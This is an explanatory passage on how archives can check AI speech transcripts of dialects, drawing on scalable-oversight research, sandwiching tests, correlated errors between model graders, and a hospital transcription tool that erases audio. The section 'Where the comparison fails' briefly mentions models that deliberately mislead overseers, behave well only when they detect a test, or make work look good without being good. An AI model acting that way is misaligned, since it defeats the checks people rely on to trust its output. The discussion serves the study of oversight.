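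It seemed to help when participants first read arguments for both possible answers. They were then more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. An archive could try showing its staff two possible readings of a doubtful word instead of one.

An archive could run a sandwiching test on a dialect with many speakers. An archivist who doesn't know the dialect would correct a machine transcript using automatic checks, a second recogniser, a grammar and any other help except a speaker. Speakers would then transcribe the same segments from the audio alone. The archive would need to compare both the corrected and the uncorrected transcript with the speakers' version, because checking can make a transcript worse. Suppose 150 of 200 segments are correct before checking. If the archivist fixes 10 incorrect segments but introduces errors into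 18 correct ones, the share of correct segments falls from 75% to 71%. No one seems to have published such a test for dialect transcripts.

Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user with little software expertise guides a model towards a document that meets their needs, and an expert judges only the final version. That user has some idea of the result they want, but an archivist has to find out what someone else said.

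Archives are unlikely to find a ready-made solution in research on scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also reports no known research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, which an archive with 120,000 segments would need to do.

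### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An archive without enough people might use a second model as a checker. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are, using a formula of the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

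Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than that, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. Across 130 models, κ tended to rise with accuracy, meaning that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes.

The team also had nine models grade other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. The graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The preference remained after the team controlled for accuracy. The team didn't test whether making a grader less similar would remove the preference, so this is only a correlation.

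*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* explains that such a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, and a correct answer as wrong if it would have made a mistake. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A checker that normalises Bavarian would likewise accept *kein* and reject *koa*, so an archive that relied on it would choose the less faithful transcript.

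Recent tests on other subjects found similar overlaps:

- **Colombian law.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which.
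- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

These results are for language models, and speech recognisers may differ from one another more. *Beyond Word Error Rate* compared eleven dictation systems and found that systems with similar error rates failed in different ways. Some left out many whispered words that others transcribed, so a second recogniser could help find speech that the first one missed.

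A recogniser may also have been trained on another recogniser's transcripts. Whisper large-v3 transcribed much of the speech in *Granary*, a dataset of 25 European languages with about 643,000 hours after filtering. If a recogniser trained on *Granary* agrees with Whisper, the agreement may only reflect that training.

A recogniser can also hide errors in the speech it is checking. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) cites a study of synthetic speech in which a recogniser masked mispronunciations by transcribing what the voice should have said. An archive could have this problem if it checked transcripts by having a synthetic voice read them aloud and then transcribing the result.

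A low κ isn't enough if both models are usually wrong. Two models that each standardise most dialect words will agree mainly on wrong words, even if their errors are independent and κ is 0.

### Testing on a related dialect

When a dialect has few speakers or none, an archive can test its model and its checking methods on a related dialect that people still speak. This assumes that the model makes the same kinds of error at about the same rate in both dialects, and that the checks catch about the same share of those errors.

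An archive that used the fine-tuned model's Bengali result for Sylhet to predict its result for Kishoreganj would have overestimated the share of dialect words kept by a factor of more than three. The samples were small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The model may have been trained on more speech from the related dialect, or that dialect may share more words with the standard language. Its recordings may also be clearer, though an archive can reduce this difference by using tapes that the same fieldworker made with the same recorder in a neighbouring valley.

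Testing several related dialects is also better than testing one. If a model keeps 5%, 8% and 40% of the dialect words in three of them, the archive should report that range for its own dialect, not the average of 18%. The archive can test whether results from some dialects predict results for another by predicting one of these three from the other two. If such predictions are poor where speakers can check them, they will probably be no better for a dialect without speakers.

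Speakers of a related dialect may also be able to say that a reading is wrong without knowing the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from this kind of partial knowledge. In the simplest case, each question has k options and a person rules out one wrong option at random. A correct answer never matches the ruled-out option. If the model is wrong, its answer matches that option with probability 1/(k − 1), so

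error rate = (k − 1) × share of answers that match the ruled-out option

With four options and matches on 10% of questions, the estimated error rate is 30%. This estimate depends on people ruling out wrong options at random, which is unlikely with dialect transcripts. A helper would reject "New Zealand" as a reading of a Cantonese insult much more readily than *kein* as a reading of *koa*, so the estimate would miss much of the normalisation.

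### Where the comparison fails

An archive can check a random sample of segments to estimate how common errors are in the rest of the collection. This works because a speech recogniser has no aim to deceive and doesn't make fewer errors on the segments that someone will check. Scalable oversight research is partly about models that might mislead people on purpose. A random sample wouldn't be a safe guide to a model that behaved well only when it detected a test.

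An archive can still end up with transcripts that look better than they are. In the comments on *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, one reader argued that the most likely failure is a system that designs its work to look good to its supervisors without being good. An archive could cause this by accident if it kept choosing the model that passed the most automatic checks, or if it fine-tuned a model on drafts in which its staff had overlooked *kein*.

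Another difference is that many dialects still have people who know them better than the model does. Such a person can correct a transcript years after the archive makes it. For a variety with no speakers, such as the Creole of New Orleans, the archive is worse off than researchers in a sandwiching experiment, because no expert can judge the finished transcript.

The recording also survives, so a later expert can check the text against it. By contrast, Pulitzer Center's *Researchers Say an AI-Powered Transcription Tool Used in Hospitals Invents Things* (2024), an Associated Press report, describes a Whisper-based medical tool that erases the original audio. The chief technology officer of Nabla, the company that makes the tool, confirmed that it does this for "data safety reasons". More than 30,000 clinicians had started using the tool, which had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical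 visits.

Nabla said that clinicians had to edit and approve the notes. A doctor who has just spoken to a patient may well notice an invented drug, but nobody can check a doubtful note against the recording a year later. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". Archives must consider privacy too, but the custodian of the Muruwari tapes protects it by restricting who can hear them, which preserves the recordings as evidence.

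Keeping the audio doesn't help readers who can't hear it. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology programme at Gallaudet University, told the reporters that deaf and hard-of-hearing people have no way to identify invented text among the rest. These readers depend on someone else to check the transcript, and on a label showing how much that person checked.
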